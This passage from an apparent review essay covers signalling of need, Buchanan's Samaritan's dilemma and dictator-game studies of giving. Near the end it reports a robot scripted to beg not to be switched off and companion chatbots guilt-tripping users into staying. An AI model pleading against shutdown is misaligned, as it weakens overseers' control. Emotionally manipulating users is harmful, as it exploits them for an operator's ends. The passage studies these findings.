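Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, generalise the argument. They model a signaller's fitness as the benefit of what it receives combined with a trade-off that depends on how much it asks for. For honesty to last, a signaller that asks for slightly more than the receiver wants to give must lose more than it gains. This condition fixes how steeply the trade-off changes around the honest request but doesn't restrict its total, so an honest signal can itself lower the signaller's fitness, leave it unchanged or even raise it. They want biologists to abandon the handicap principle.

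Critics of the handicap principle are right that cost alone explains little. A costly signal fails if liars can produce it as easily as honest signallers and have as much to gain. Whether the principle should be abandoned depends partly on what one takes it to claim, because the peacock version already concerned a tail that weak males can't sustain. The mathematics can show only that a signal could impose little cost on honest signallers. How often real signals do so remains an empirical question.

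In all the models of need, the receiver has a positive stake in the signaller, and so a motive to help. These disputes are only about how the receiver finds out whom to help.

### Donors that give without being asked

A donor that cares enough doesn't need a plea. Giving costs it 1 − U, and an average signaller gains 1 − V + pV. A donor that knows nothing about the signaller's state should therefore give when

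w > (1 − U) / (1 − V + pV)

In the worked case, the threshold is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. A donor with a weight of 0.7 waits for a plea, while one with a weight of 0.8 gives unasked if nobody ever pleads. Even the second donor would do better with honest signals, because it would rather not give water to the healthy.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025), in *Maynard Smith revisited*, tested this threshold with artificial agents that learned by trial and error. The agents used Q-learning, which means they kept a running estimate of the reward from each action in each situation and gradually came to prefer the action with the highest estimate. Each pair played 500 rounds, choosing actions at random in the first 50, and there were 1,000 runs for each setting. The signaller could stay silent, send a weak signal at a cost of 0.25 or send a strong one at a cost of 0.75. Each agent's reward was its own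 survival plus r times the other's. The results below are for the learning settings that worked best.

| r | V | U | Predicted choice for the donor | Donors that learned it | Signallers that learned to stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Always keep | 97.1% | 83.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Always give | 94.6% | 46.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Always give | 48.2% | 82.4% |

The predicted choice was always the most common, though in two cases it occurred in fewer than half the runs. In the third setting, another 38.5 percent of donors alternated between giving and keeping. This may be because a healthy signaller gains so little from the water that giving beats keeping by only 0.175, compared with 0.62 in the second setting, leaving the agents a smaller difference to learn from. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi instead attribute the alternation to the setting being close to the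 threshold, but by their own formula the threshold there is at most 0.2, which isn't very close to the r of 0.9.

The experiment can't support the paper's further claim that the game gives signallers no incentive to signal honestly. In each run p was either 0 or 1, so the signaller was either always needy or always healthy and had nothing to report. In all three settings, the donor's best choice is also the same whether the signaller is needy or healthy. The agents' estimates depended on what both players had done in the previous round, so a donor could not learn to respond to the signal it had just received.

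The mathematical argument for the claim has a similar gap. It compares signalling with silence while holding the donor's action fixed, so any cost is a waste. A signal is worth its cost when it changes the donor's action. In the worked case with weights of 0.5, a donor that hears no signals keeps the water, which leaves the signaller with an average payoff of 1.10 and the donor with 1.30. If pleas cost 0.05 and the donor answers them, the payoffs rise to 1.30 and about 1.34. Both do better with signals in this case, whereas with 95 percent need both did better without them.

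The study shows that simple learners with a large enough stake in one another often learn to give without being asked, while those whose stake is too small to outweigh what they lose by giving learn to keep what they have. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi add that giving would never be evolutionarily stable if the agents cared only about their own payoffs. They did not run that version, but the result follows directly from the rules of the game.

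Animals sometimes give without being asked. Biologists call this proactive prosociality, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite primates that care for infants other than their own. They also describe a model by Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues in which chicks never beg but have parents who still feed them as well as they can.

### What begging birds show

Most chicks beg, but their parents already have a stake in them, so studies of begging are weak evidence on whether a stake is necessary. They are much better evidence on how honest begging is and what the birds give up to keep it honest.

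The evidence that begging honestly signals need is fairly consistent. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, write that needier offspring generally beg more intensely. *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* (2026) describes the common view that parents use begging intensity to decide how much food to bring and which chick to feed. But it also notes that natural selection should lead chicks to demand more than their parents want to provide, because a chick's own survival matters more to it than its siblings' survival does.

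The evidence on cost is more mixed. When Bergstrom and Lachmann wrote about cost-free signals in 1998, recent measurements suggested that begging used little energy, and some researchers had begun to doubt that costly signalling applied to nestlings at all. Kane and Zollman cite several studies of animal signals that failed to find the large costs the handicap principle predicts, and at least one that found them. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi mention a blue jay experiment that supported the principle, in which honesty persisted when signals were costly and disappeared when they cost little.

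*Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* (2025) reports that chicks made to beg harder were no less healthy for it. Their begging rates were higher than those in 83 percent of earlier studies, though still within the natural range. This is evidence against the idea that honest begging is a heavy burden. It is weaker evidence against the idea that dishonest begging is, because the burden might rise sharply only when a chick begs for more than it needs. To test this, researchers would have to make well-fed chicks beg, which they don't do voluntarily. Histamine-like drugs may make them beg, but these also interfere with the immune system, so they are poorly suited to a study of health.

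Even a good measurement of the cost of begging would be hard to interpret. A standard model by the biologist Charles Godfray predicts that an honest chick's cost is proportional to what its parent loses by feeding it. For full siblings, the cost is one and a half times the parent's loss from providing food beyond what the least needy chick would receive. Számadó and colleagues showed in 2019 that if the cost of begging can depend on the chick's condition, a cost of three quarters of the chick's own gain also keeps the chick honest. So do endless combinations of the two, including some in which begging benefits the chick. They conclude that measuring the cost of begging is meaningless unless we know how that cost varies with hunger.

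A more testable prediction comes from the 2003 work on the limits of free signals. Free and informative begging is most likely to last early in a chick's growth, when parents can meet the whole brood's demands fairly easily and a chick that has had enough gains little from another mouthful. Later, when even the best-fed chick could use more, begging should become either costly or less informative.

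## How concern for others can be exploited: the Samaritan's dilemma

In the models of begging, a chick's hunger is random, and the chick chooses only how to signal it. People, however, can often influence how needy they become. Someone who expects help has less reason to save, insure herself or look for work, so a helper who cares about her can end up encouraging the need that the help is meant to relieve.

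James Buchanan's *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975) models this problem as a game in which a Samaritan decides whether to help and a recipient decides whether to work. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The table, as given in Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, lists the Samaritan's rank first.

| | Recipient works | Recipient doesn't work |
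|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan prefers helping to refusing whether the recipient works (4 versus 2) or not (3 versus 1). She can see that he will help either way, and she prefers not to work if he helps. If he were going to refuse, she would work.

Deciding first doesn't solve the Samaritan's problem. If he could bind himself to refuse help, the recipient would work, but he would end up with his third choice instead of his second. A promise to help her only if she works would get her to work and give him his favourite outcome. But if she tested the promise by staying idle, his payoff would be 1 if he refused and 3 if he helped, so he would help.

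Buchanan also described a passive version, in which the Samaritan prefers not to help someone who is coping but steps in if she isn't. This game has two stable outcomes. Either she works and he leaves her alone, or she stops working and he supports her. If she moves first, she can choose the second outcome by getting into trouble.

An essay on ProMarket explains Buchanan's solution. The Samaritan refuses to help for a while, puts up with watching the recipient go hungry, and helps again once she has started to work. Buchanan called this strategic courage and thought modern people were too soft for it. An article from FEE, an American free-market think tank, repeats his example of a teacher who raises one complaining student's grade and soon gets more complaints.

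Concern for the recipient is less obviously the cause of the dilemma. She is happiest when she gets help and doesn't work, so a Samaritan who cared only about her welfare should be happy with that too, but the Samaritan in the table isn't. Dughera and Marciano (2022), in *Altruism and Strategic Courage*, therefore find that altruism alone can't explain the dilemma, and add a term for how much the Samaritan dislikes helping someone who makes no effort in return. They also find that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to withhold help.

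A Samaritan who resents idleness enough to refuse help may not get much work out of the recipient either. In a version in Rasmusen's textbook *Games and Information*, a government would rather give nothing to a pauper who doesn't work. Neither side can then settle on one action, because the other would take advantage of it. In equilibrium, the pauper works only a fifth of the time.

### The niece who doesn't save

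A caring party can also lose money because it helps in response to need. In *Altruism and Time Consistency*, Lindbeck and Weibull (1988) study two parties who care about each other's welfare or have some similar overlapping concern. They show how one can free-ride on the other's concern, leaving both worse off than they could have been.

Suppose the tenant earns $30,000 this year and will earn nothing next year, when her uncle will have $60,000. She cares equally about both years. His concern weight is 0.5, and each of them values money by its logarithm, so an extra dollar matters more to whoever has less. Next year, he will give her money until she has half as much as he does.

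Without her uncle, the niece would save $15,000 of her $30,000. Instead, she spends it all this year, and he gives her $20,000 next year when she has nothing left. If she had saved $3,000, he would have given her $2,000 less, so she would have given up $3,000 this year to be only $1,000 better off next year.

The same $20,000 could have done more good. If she were sure of getting exactly that amount whatever she did, she would save $5,000 and live on $25,000 in each year, which she prefers to $30,000 followed by $20,000. Her uncle would have as much money as before, and she would be happier. But he can't credibly promise her the $20,000, because once he saw her savings he would want to cut the gift to about $16,700. Giving her the $20,000 now wouldn't solve the problem either, because she would then do best to spend $45,000 this year, keep $5,000 and come back next year, when he would give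 her another $10,000.

The niece doesn't have to be unusually selfish for this to happen, although the example assumes she ignores what her spending costs him. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruism makes people exploitable and can therefore leave everyone in a family worse off. An altruist may waste resources to discourage later exploitation. The uncle, for example, might spend some of his savings on a kitchen he doesn't much want so that his niece can't count on that money.

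Bernheim and Stark add that altruists find agreements hard to enforce because they are reluctant to punish betrayals. Suppose the niece breaks a promise, and her uncle can make her lose 4 by giving up 1 himself. A stranger with no concern for her would be only 1 worse off after punishing her this way, but the uncle also counts half of her loss as his own, so he would be 3 worse off. If she knows this, she has less reason to keep her word to him than to the stranger.

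### Faking, exaggerating and becoming needy on purpose

A signaller can exploit concern by faking a need, exaggerating a real one, or becoming needy on purpose. A tenant who says she lost her job when she still has it is faking. If she lost a week's wages and says she lost a month's, she is exaggerating. If she spends her savings because she expects her uncle to pay the rent, she is becoming needy on purpose.

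Strategic neediness doesn't require a lie, whereas faking and exaggerating work by giving the counterpart a false belief. The niece really is broke, and she could prove it. This makes strategic neediness much harder to deal with. It is also harder to recognise, because someone who saved nothing expecting help looks just like someone who was never able to save. People probably don't always know which of the two they are themselves.

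How far help discourages effort depends partly on the kind of help. Sescon gives the example of a farming family that works four hours a day and doesn't grow quite enough to eat. If they get just enough food to make up the shortfall, they keep working four hours. If they get more than that, they may cut back to two. If they have unused land and get a small tractor and training, they may work eight, because the help makes their work more productive. But if they get a tractor and have no spare land for it, they may rent it out and work less.

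In Philippine household data, Sescon found that gifts and remittances tended to go with less work overall, but with longer hours among people who already worked a lot. This is at best suggestive evidence of strategic neediness, because relatives may well send more money to people who can't find work, which would produce the same overall pattern without anyone taking advantage of them.

### Defences and the people they turn away

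The uncle's problem is partly self-control, since he can decide in January not to bail out his niece and then change his mind when he sees her in December. In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, Schelling (1980) asks why people struggle to do what they have already decided to do, and which tactics help them. The uncle could lock his money away, or tell the whole family his decision so that going back on it would embarrass him.

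A helper who sets a rule for limiting help has to keep it even when they would most like to break it. Someone who helps only people who work, for example, must turn away a person too ill to work. Making an exception for illness would avoid this, but it would also give people a reason to claim to be ill.

Committing to a gift in advance can also remove a useful incentive. Suppose that next year the niece can either earn $1,000 elsewhere or do an unpaid job that saves her uncle $4,000. If he decides on his gift afterwards, she ends up with a third of their combined money, so doing the job leaves her $1,000 better off than working elsewhere. If he has fixed the gift in advance, she takes the $1,000 elsewhere. Economists call the first case the rotten kid theorem, because even a selfish child then acts in the family's interest.

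Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, identifies when the altruist gets his best outcome by moving first and when by moving last. Moving first works if, at the margin, the selfish person's action affects only her own payoff, as the niece's saving does. Moving last works if she can't change how much it costs him to make her better off. The niece can, because arriving broke lowers that cost, since a dollar does more for someone who has nothing.

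In the earlier case, 30 percent of signallers are needy and conceding lowers the counterpart's own payoff by 10. A counterpart with a weight of 0.5 comes out 10 ahead when it helps someone needy and 7.5 behind when it helps someone who isn't. If everyone pleads, helping them all would lose it an average of 2.25 per person, so without a check it refuses everyone. A perfect check would let it help only the needy and gain an average of 3 per person, so the check is worth up to 3 per person to it.

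Requiring proof of need turns away people who can't document their trouble, such as a tenant who lost a cash-in-hand job. It also lets through people who allowed themselves to become needy because they expected help, unless they must also show how they got into difficulty. In an opinion column, *Good Samaritans and health insurance*, Sutter points out that we can often judge whether a friend's distress was beyond his control because we know him well, while government programmes mostly help strangers.

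The uncle could give in kind by paying the landlord directly, which would deter a niece who wanted cash for a holiday. Help in kind fails people with a different need, such as a tenant whose rent is covered but who can't afford her medicine. It also fails when the recipient can sell what she gets, as Smith's beggar did with the old coat.

If the uncle can commit to giving his niece no more than $10,000, she saves $10,000 and lives on $20,000 in each year. This is better for him than supporting her without a cap. But if she falls ill and has to spend everything this year on treatment, she will have only $10,000 next year, even though he would want to give her $20,000. A cap is hardest on people in the worst trouble, who may have done nothing to cause it.

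Sutter mentions ambulance rides and wilderness rescues, where charging a fee discourages people from taking advantage of the help. He notes that some people who need rescuing can't pay.

Changing what the signaller does beforehand may reduce free-riding. In *Altruism and Time Consistency*, Lindbeck and Weibull suggest that compulsory social security could do this. If the law made the niece save, she couldn't arrive broke by choice, but it would also take money from somebody who needed it badly this year. In *Raising Children to Work Hard*, Lindbeck and Nyberg (2001) consider parents who know they could never bring themselves to cut a child off. These parents may teach the child to feel guilt or shame at not supporting herself. A child who fails through no fault of her own will presumably feel some of that shame too, and may not ask for help when she should.

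One response to the dilemma is to hand the decision to someone else. Schelling's earlier work on bargaining treats an agent as a means of commitment, because the agent may have instructions that are hard to change or incentives that differ from the appointer's. A niece who might wear down her uncle would be less likely to wear down a trustee. Schmidtchen (1999), in *To Help or not to Help*, compares delegation with two alternatives, punishing the recipient in repeated play and changing the structure of the game, and concludes that only delegation works.

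That conclusion seems too strong. If both sides know which round is the last, the Samaritan will certainly help in it, so his threats to withhold help in earlier rounds are not credible. But if neither knows when their dealings will end and both are patient enough, the threat of several rounds without help can in theory keep the recipient working. Sescon also argues that a giver who moves first can avoid the dilemma by choosing the amount of help carefully.

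For delegation to work, an agent who doesn't care about the recipients must still follow the conditional rule and help those who work. An agent who refuses everyone gets the Samaritan his third choice in Buchanan's table, which is worse for him than being exploited. The niece must also have no way to get the decision reversed by ringing her uncle. Even then, the agent will turn away people the uncle would have helped if he had met them, because the rule doesn't allow for their circumstances.

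Delegating to a less caring agent is not always the right choice either. *Samaritan agents?* (2003) examines whether aid donors should delegate to an agent who minds inequality less than they do, and finds that the answer depends on whether committing a larger share to recipients who use aid less productively would be more efficient. An aid agency may also be no tougher than the donor. *The Samaritan bureaucracy in international transfers* uses Buchanan's model to explain how giving through organisations committed to transferring resources can have perverse results. Some people may delegate mainly to avoid feeling bad about refusing, a motive that laboratory experiments on delegated selfishness examine.

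### Why exposure isn't a mistake

Concern for others can be worth having despite the risk of exploitation. The counterpart with a weight of 0.5 gains 10, by its own standards, whenever it helps someone who is really in need, and a self-interested maximiser never gets this gain. The caring counterpart loses only when the need is false, or when the need is real but the prospect of help brought it about.

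Being fooled sometimes can therefore be part of a good policy. If four out of five pleas are true and this counterpart can't check them, it gains 6.5 per plea on average by answering them all. If it refused them all, it would never be fooled, but it would gain nothing. Answering every plea is worthwhile as long as more than about 43 percent are true.

Marciano (2022), in *Sado-masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, goes further, arguing that the situation is "not a dilemma at all" for a sufficiently altruistic Samaritan. The outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. In Buchanan's table, for example, the recipient already has her favourite outcome, so any change would hurt her. The case of the uncle and niece is different because a fixed gift would have been better for both.

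Buchanan would probably not have accepted this as an answer. According to the ProMarket essay, he knew that a Samaritan who enjoyed giving would be content, but left such enjoyment out of his model because he was troubled by the asymmetry between one person who helps and another who makes no effort. Whether that asymmetry is objectionable when both are content is a moral question that can't be settled by comparing payoffs.

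### A test of exposure

How easily a counterpart can be exploited depends on the size of its stake, whether it can verify need, whether it can commit, and whose resources it spends. The table applies these questions to the uncle, the car company whose parts maker asks for early payment, and an imaginary AI agent that handles refunds for a shop.

| | Uncle | Car company | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
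| How large is its stake? | Large, because he cares about her | Large if the supplier is hard to replace, otherwise small | Depends on how its training and instructions weigh customers' hardship |
| Can it verify? | Fairly well, because he knows her history | It can ask for accounts, but they may not show why the cash ran out | Only from the messages and records it has access to |
| Can it commit? | Poorly, because he will still care next year | Partly, for example by lining up a second supplier | Yes, if the shop sets a refund limit that it can't override |
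| Whose resources does it spend? | His own | The shareholders' | The shop's |

A signaller can exploit a counterpart only if the counterpart has a stake in it. That stake can be purely practical. For example, a supplier that knows a car company can't easily replace it can let its reserves run down and then ask the company for rescue. Lindbeck and Weibull draw a similar connection to what the Hungarian economist János Kornai called soft budget constraints, where an organisation's units overspend because they expect someone to cover their losses.

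The defence of caring works only for someone who uses his own resources to help. If an agent with a weight of 0.5 spends 10 of its principal's money on a needy stranger, it may count the result as a gain of 10. A principal with a weight of zero has lost 10, even though the plea was true. Trials in which AI agents spend a principal's money raise this problem directly.

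## Laboratory experiments on giving: altruism, empathy, reputation and norms

In the dictator game, an experimenter gives one person, the dictator, some money, often $10, and asks how much of it she wants to pass to someone else. The recipient can't refuse the offer, retaliate or give anything in return, and normally neither learns who the other is. A dictator who cared only about her own earnings would keep all of it.

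A landlord who gives his tenant more time to pay may be kind, or he may want to avoid the cost of an empty flat. The dictator in a dictator game has no rent to recover and no law requiring her to give, so if she gives anything, she must be moved by altruism, empathy, reputation or norms. Experimenters try to separate these motives by changing one thing at a time, such as who the recipient is or who can see the result. In most versions the recipient shows no need, so the experiments are better evidence about the motives a plea has to appeal to than about pleas themselves.

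Most people give something. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of more than a hundred papers and found that dictators gave about 28 percent of the money on average, and that about 36 percent gave nothing.

### Altruism and what a dollar is worth

Altruism alone explains less of this giving than one might expect. If two students find a dollar equally useful, as the haggling seller and buyer do, concern alone justifies a gift only if the giver's weight on the other's welfare is above 1, meaning that the giver cares more about the other student than about themselves. Even the uncle, whose weight is 0.5, would keep the whole $10 if he were playing with someone as well off as he is.

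A taste for fairness also has trouble explaining how much people give. Andreoni and Bernheim note that typically 20 to 30 percent of dictators give exactly half. Someone who weighed fairness smoothly against money would always give slightly less than half, because very close to an even split, keeping another dime barely makes the result less fair but still leaves them a dime richer.

Altruism should matter more when the recipient can make better use of the money than the dictator can. Eckel and Grossman (1996) tested this in *Altruism in Anonymous Dictator Games* by replacing the anonymous student recipient with the American Red Cross. The average gift roughly tripled, from about a tenth of the money to just under a third. The procedure hid each dictator's choice even from the experimenters, so dictators had little reason to give for the sake of their reputation.

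The concern weight would predict this if people thought a dollar did much more good in a disaster than in their own pockets. But most people have also been taught to give to charities like the Red Cross, and not to a random student, so some of the increase may come from a norm. Engel also found that dictators gave more to recipients whom the experimenters presented as deserving, though a norm may also explain some of the increase in many of those experiments.

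### Empathy and the chance to escape

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested whether people who feel for a victim want to help her or only to stop feeling bad themselves. In their best-known experiment, from 1981, 44 female students watched another young woman, Elaine, apparently receiving electric shocks and finding them very hard to bear. The experimenters then offered each student the chance to take Elaine's place.

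Half of the students knew that if they declined, they would have to keep watching. The others could leave. The experimenters also told half of each group that Elaine's interests and values were much like their own, which they expected to increase empathy, and told the rest that she was quite different. There were 11 students in each of the four groups, and this is how many offered to take the shocks:

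| | Could leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

Students who felt little for Elaine mostly helped when that was the only way to stop watching her suffer, and left when they could. Students who thought Elaine was like them mostly helped even when they could leave. Batson took this as evidence of real concern for her welfare.

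In 1987, Robert Cialdini and his colleagues argued instead that empathy makes people sad, and that they help because helping cheers them up, which walking away wouldn't do. In one of their experiments, they gave some participants a placebo and said it would keep their mood from changing for a while. These participants, who believed that helping couldn't make them feel better, helped less, even when they felt a lot of empathy. Batson's group responded with experiments in which participants who felt empathy still helped even when they expected something else to cheer them up soon.

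The two sides disagree about the helper's motive, which matters to the signaller too. If the helper is only trying to end his own discomfort, her plea works best where he can't easily get away from it.

### What happens when the recipient can ask

In *The power of asking*, Andreoni and Rao (2011) let some recipients communicate with the dictator. In their first experiment, 238 people each played two rounds of a $10 dictator game, with a different anonymous partner each time. The groups differed only in who could send a written note before the dictator made her final decision.

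| Who could write | Average share given |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 15% |
| Only the dictator | 6% |
| Only the recipient | 24% |
| The dictator, then the recipient | 27% |
| The recipient, then the dictator | 30% |

Both groups with two-way messages gave clearly more than the silent group. The evidence for a request on its own is weaker, because the difference from the silent group is statistically significant only after leaving out recipients who asked for more than half.

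Dictators who could write without hearing back gave the least. Thirty-nine percent of their notes expressed remorse, often just the words "I'm sorry", and only 3 percent mentioned fairness. Andreoni and Rao suggest that apologizing relieved some of their guilt and made it easier to keep the money. When dictators wrote first but knew that the recipient would reply, only 5 percent of notes expressed remorse, and the dictators proposed to give 26 percent on average, so expecting a plea was enough to raise giving before the recipient had written anything.

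Recipients who asked for more got more, up to a point. Fifty-nine percent asked for exactly half, and about two in five of those got it. Those who asked for more than half got an average of 15 percent, no more than recipients who couldn't ask.

What the recipients wrote seemed to make no difference to giving once Andreoni and Rao took account of the amount requested. This is weak evidence that describing hardship doesn't work, because only about one request in seven mentioned need. The recipients were also taking part in the same experiment as the dictators, so few of them can have had much hardship to describe. In other dictator games, messages that explained why the recipient needed the money have increased giving.

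The second experiment, with 40 people, looked for the same effect without any plea. Everyone filled in one form as a dictator and another as a recipient before learning which role they would have. Those who became dictators gave 22 percent, compared with 6 percent for the equivalent group in the first experiment. They had read no request from anyone else, and the experimenters did not use the ones they had written themselves. Some still gave nothing. These people had asked for an even split as recipients just as often as everyone else, so they can't have been in much doubt about what the other person wanted.

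Andreoni and Rao think that asking works mainly by making the dictator consider the recipient's position, which they call empathy. They leave open whether she then cares about him or just finds it harder to tell herself that keeping the money is fine. They cite an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) in which roughly half the participants chose not to find out how their decision would affect the other person. Grossman (2010) found the same when participants stayed ignorant by default. The share choosing ignorance fell to a quarter when they had to choose one way or the other, and to 3 percent when they would find out unless they opted out.

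A maximiser leaves a hardship letter unopened because the contents can't affect its decision, whereas some of these people seem to have left theirs unopened for fear that reading it would change their minds. An observer could easily confuse the two. But someone in the second group may well concede if the signaller can get her to read the letter, so a default that puts the facts in front of her matters a great deal.

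### Who can tell

Andreoni and Bernheim ran their experiment on 59 pairs of Wisconsin undergraduates, with $20 for each pair. Everyone in the room saw how much each recipient received, but not whether the dictator or a random draw had set the amount, so they could attribute a small gift to chance.

In one version, the random draw gave the recipient either $1 or $19. When dictators always decided for themselves, 69 percent gave half and one person in 29 gave $1. As the odds of a random draw went up, more dictators gave exactly $1. When chance decided three rounds out of four, 48 percent gave $1 and 34 percent gave half. The same people made all of these choices, and the recipient's need never changed.

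About half of the dictators who had split the money evenly stopped doing so once an ungenerous gift could be blamed on chance. The other half may still have cared who was watching, because chance never produced an even split and anyone who gave half still got full credit for it. The experiment therefore can't show how many people would have given half in secret.

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me*, gave dictators a way to avoid the recipient's judgement. After a dictator had decided how to split $10, the experimenters offered her $9 to leave instead. The recipient would then get nothing and never learn of the game. Across two studies, about a third of the dictators accepted.

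Paying $1 to leave a $10 game is an odd choice for either a selfish person or an altruist. A selfish person should stay and keep the $10. An altruist could stay, give the recipient $1 and have the same $9 left. Almost nobody paid to leave when the recipient was never going to find out about the game anyway, so the people who left seem to have paid to avoid letting down someone who would know about it. People who avoid charity collectors in the street may have a similar motive.

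Paying to leave is also strong evidence that these people aren't maximisers, even though their recipients got nothing. Maximisers have no reason to avoid a request, since they can always refuse without losing anything. A signaller has to reach such a person before she can get away, and may then receive money she would rather not have given.

### What people think one ought to do

Norms are harder to isolate, because following a norm usually also makes a person look good. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, measured the norm separately from the behaviour. They asked 199 people who weren't playing to rate each possible choice in a dictator game, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Raters could earn $5 or $10 by matching the most common rating in their session, so they had a reason to report what they thought others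 would say, even if they disagreed.

Some raters read about an ordinary game in which the dictator starts with $10. Others read about a version in which both players start with $5 and the dictator may give or take. The possible outcomes are identical, but the ratings weren't. On a scale from −1 to 1, the averages were:

| Dictator ends with / recipient ends with | Starting with $10 and giving | Starting with $5 each |
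|---|---|---|
| $10 / $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8 / $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6 / $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 / $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Raters thought it slightly appropriate to give someone $4 but slightly inappropriate to take $1 from someone who had $5, even though the person ends up with $4 either way.

Ratings like these can change what someone does. In the ordinary game, a dictator who values each point on the scale at $2.85 and otherwise cares only about her own money would keep everything, because that is worth $7.72 to her after subtracting the discomfort of doing something inappropriate, while an even split is worth $7.48. In the other version, she would leave the recipient's $5 alone, because that is worth $7.65 to her and taking it is worth $7.44. Only people who value a point at between about $2.73 and $2.99 would switch in this way, and real behaviour is much less neat than this calculation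 suggests.

Krupka and Weber tested their ratings on new players and on several earlier experiments, including the one in which people paid to leave. The ratings and the money together explained much of the difference in behaviour between versions. They estimate that people would give up roughly $5 to do something socially appropriate rather than inappropriate, and this figure was fairly stable across experiments.

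In 2014, Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed the data in Engel's study and confirmed most of his findings. But Engel had found no significant effect from letting dictators take money as well as give it, whereas they found that it reduced giving substantially. Altruism doesn't easily explain this result. If a dictator gives $2 because she values the recipient's welfare, being able to take his money shouldn't change her mind. The result makes more sense if she is trying to avoid the most selfish choice, because giving nothing looks less bad when she could have taken his money.

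People who keep the money mostly know what others think of it. In the ordinary dictator game, 82 percent of raters called giving nothing very inappropriate. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) used the same method and found similar ratings among dictators, recipients and people with no part in the game. Reminding a counterpart of the norm is therefore unlikely to tell him anything new, though it may still help by making the norm harder to ignore while he decides. A display of need might also change which norm he thinks applies, as when a late payment turns out to be due to a death in the family. None of these experiments tested whether displays of need have that effect, because the recipients' need was the same throughout.

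### Paying somebody else to refuse

People can also avoid following a norm by hiring someone to decide for them. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had some participants repeatedly divide money between themselves and a recipient, while others hired agents to do it for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

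Principals could see how agents had behaved and switch to a different one, and agents did better when hired, so an agent who gave away a lot of a principal's money was likely to lose the work. The principal only picked an agent and never had to take anything from anyone herself, while the agent could feel that he was only doing the job. Together they left the recipient with less than the principals would probably have given deciding alone.

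The niece's uncle was supposed to appoint a trustee because he was too soft-hearted to protect his own interests. These principals didn't have that excuse, because nobody was taking advantage of them. The agent had a practical interest in the principal and no comparable reason to care about the recipient. Someone who pleads with a letting agent or a debt collector may be in a similar position. Her landlord may well feel sorry for her, but the letting agent keeps his job by not passing that sympathy on.

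The recipients in this experiment couldn't plead with anyone, so we can't learn from it how much a plea to the agent would have helped. An agent who has to read a request might feel some of the empathy that Andreoni and Rao found in dictators. Acting on it would lose him business and give the recipient the principal's money, whereas a dictator gives away his own.

### A robot that asks to stay on

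Elaine was acting and received no shocks, but the students offered to take her place because they believed she was suffering. Concern depends on what the counterpart believes, which may be completely wrong. A signaller with no welfare could therefore win a concession, as long as the counterpart responds as if it had some.

Horstmann and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, analysed data from 85 people who had each spent some time with a small humanoid robot. Each person was then alone with it and could switch it off. The robot asked about half of them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this left it on, while almost everyone else switched it off.

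Even the people who switched the robot off after its plea hesitated longer than those who heard no plea. They hesitated longest if the robot had been businesslike beforehand. The researchers hadn't expected this, and suggest that the robot's fear of the dark was more startling when it had shown no sign of feelings until then. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it, and others said they didn't want to go against its will.

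There is no good reason to think this robot was afraid, since the researchers had scripted the line. So the effect must have come from the people who heard it. It's less clear that the effect was empathy. Some people may have been surprised, or may have guessed that the experimenters wanted to see whether they would obey. They also gave up nothing by leaving the robot on, so even a slight reason was enough, and the experiment didn't measure how much people would give up for a machine. A test closer to the dictator game would have charged them a dollar to leave it on.

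Later work on chatbots makes it even harder to infer compassion from compliance. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected 1,200 farewells from companion apps. The chatbot responded to more than a third of them with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. The researchers then tried these tactics on about 3,300 American adults, some of whom stayed far longer than they otherwise would have. On the measure with the largest effect, people did up to 14 times as much in the chat after saying goodbye.

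People stayed mostly because they were curious about what the chatbot was hinting at or angry enough to argue with it. Needy and coercive messages were among the most likely to make people say they would stop using the app. A machine that displays distress can thus get what its operator wants from someone who doesn't pity it, at least for a few minutes, though it causes some ill will.

### People who give nothing

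Someone who gives nothing in a dictator game need not be a self-interested maximiser. With a concern weight of 0.5 and no interest in norms or reputation, she would keep $10 rather than give it to a fellow student, but would give up $900 to spare him a loss of $3,000. To identify a maximiser, an experimenter would have to keep raising the recipient's need until nearly everyone gave, and see who still gave nothing. None of these experiments raised the need in this way for the same participants.

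Andreoni and Bernheim come closest to counting the people who act only for their own gain. When nothing hid the dictators' choices, 30 percent gave nothing in one version of their experiment and 17 percent in the other. In the second version, when a $1 gift could be attributed to chance, the share giving nothing fell to 10 percent, so some of those who had kept everything did care about their image when protecting it took only $1. The remaining 10 percent was only about three people, who behaved exactly as a maximiser would. In Batson's experiment, one of the 11 students who felt similar to Elaine and were free to leave did so. These numbers are too small to establish how common such people are.

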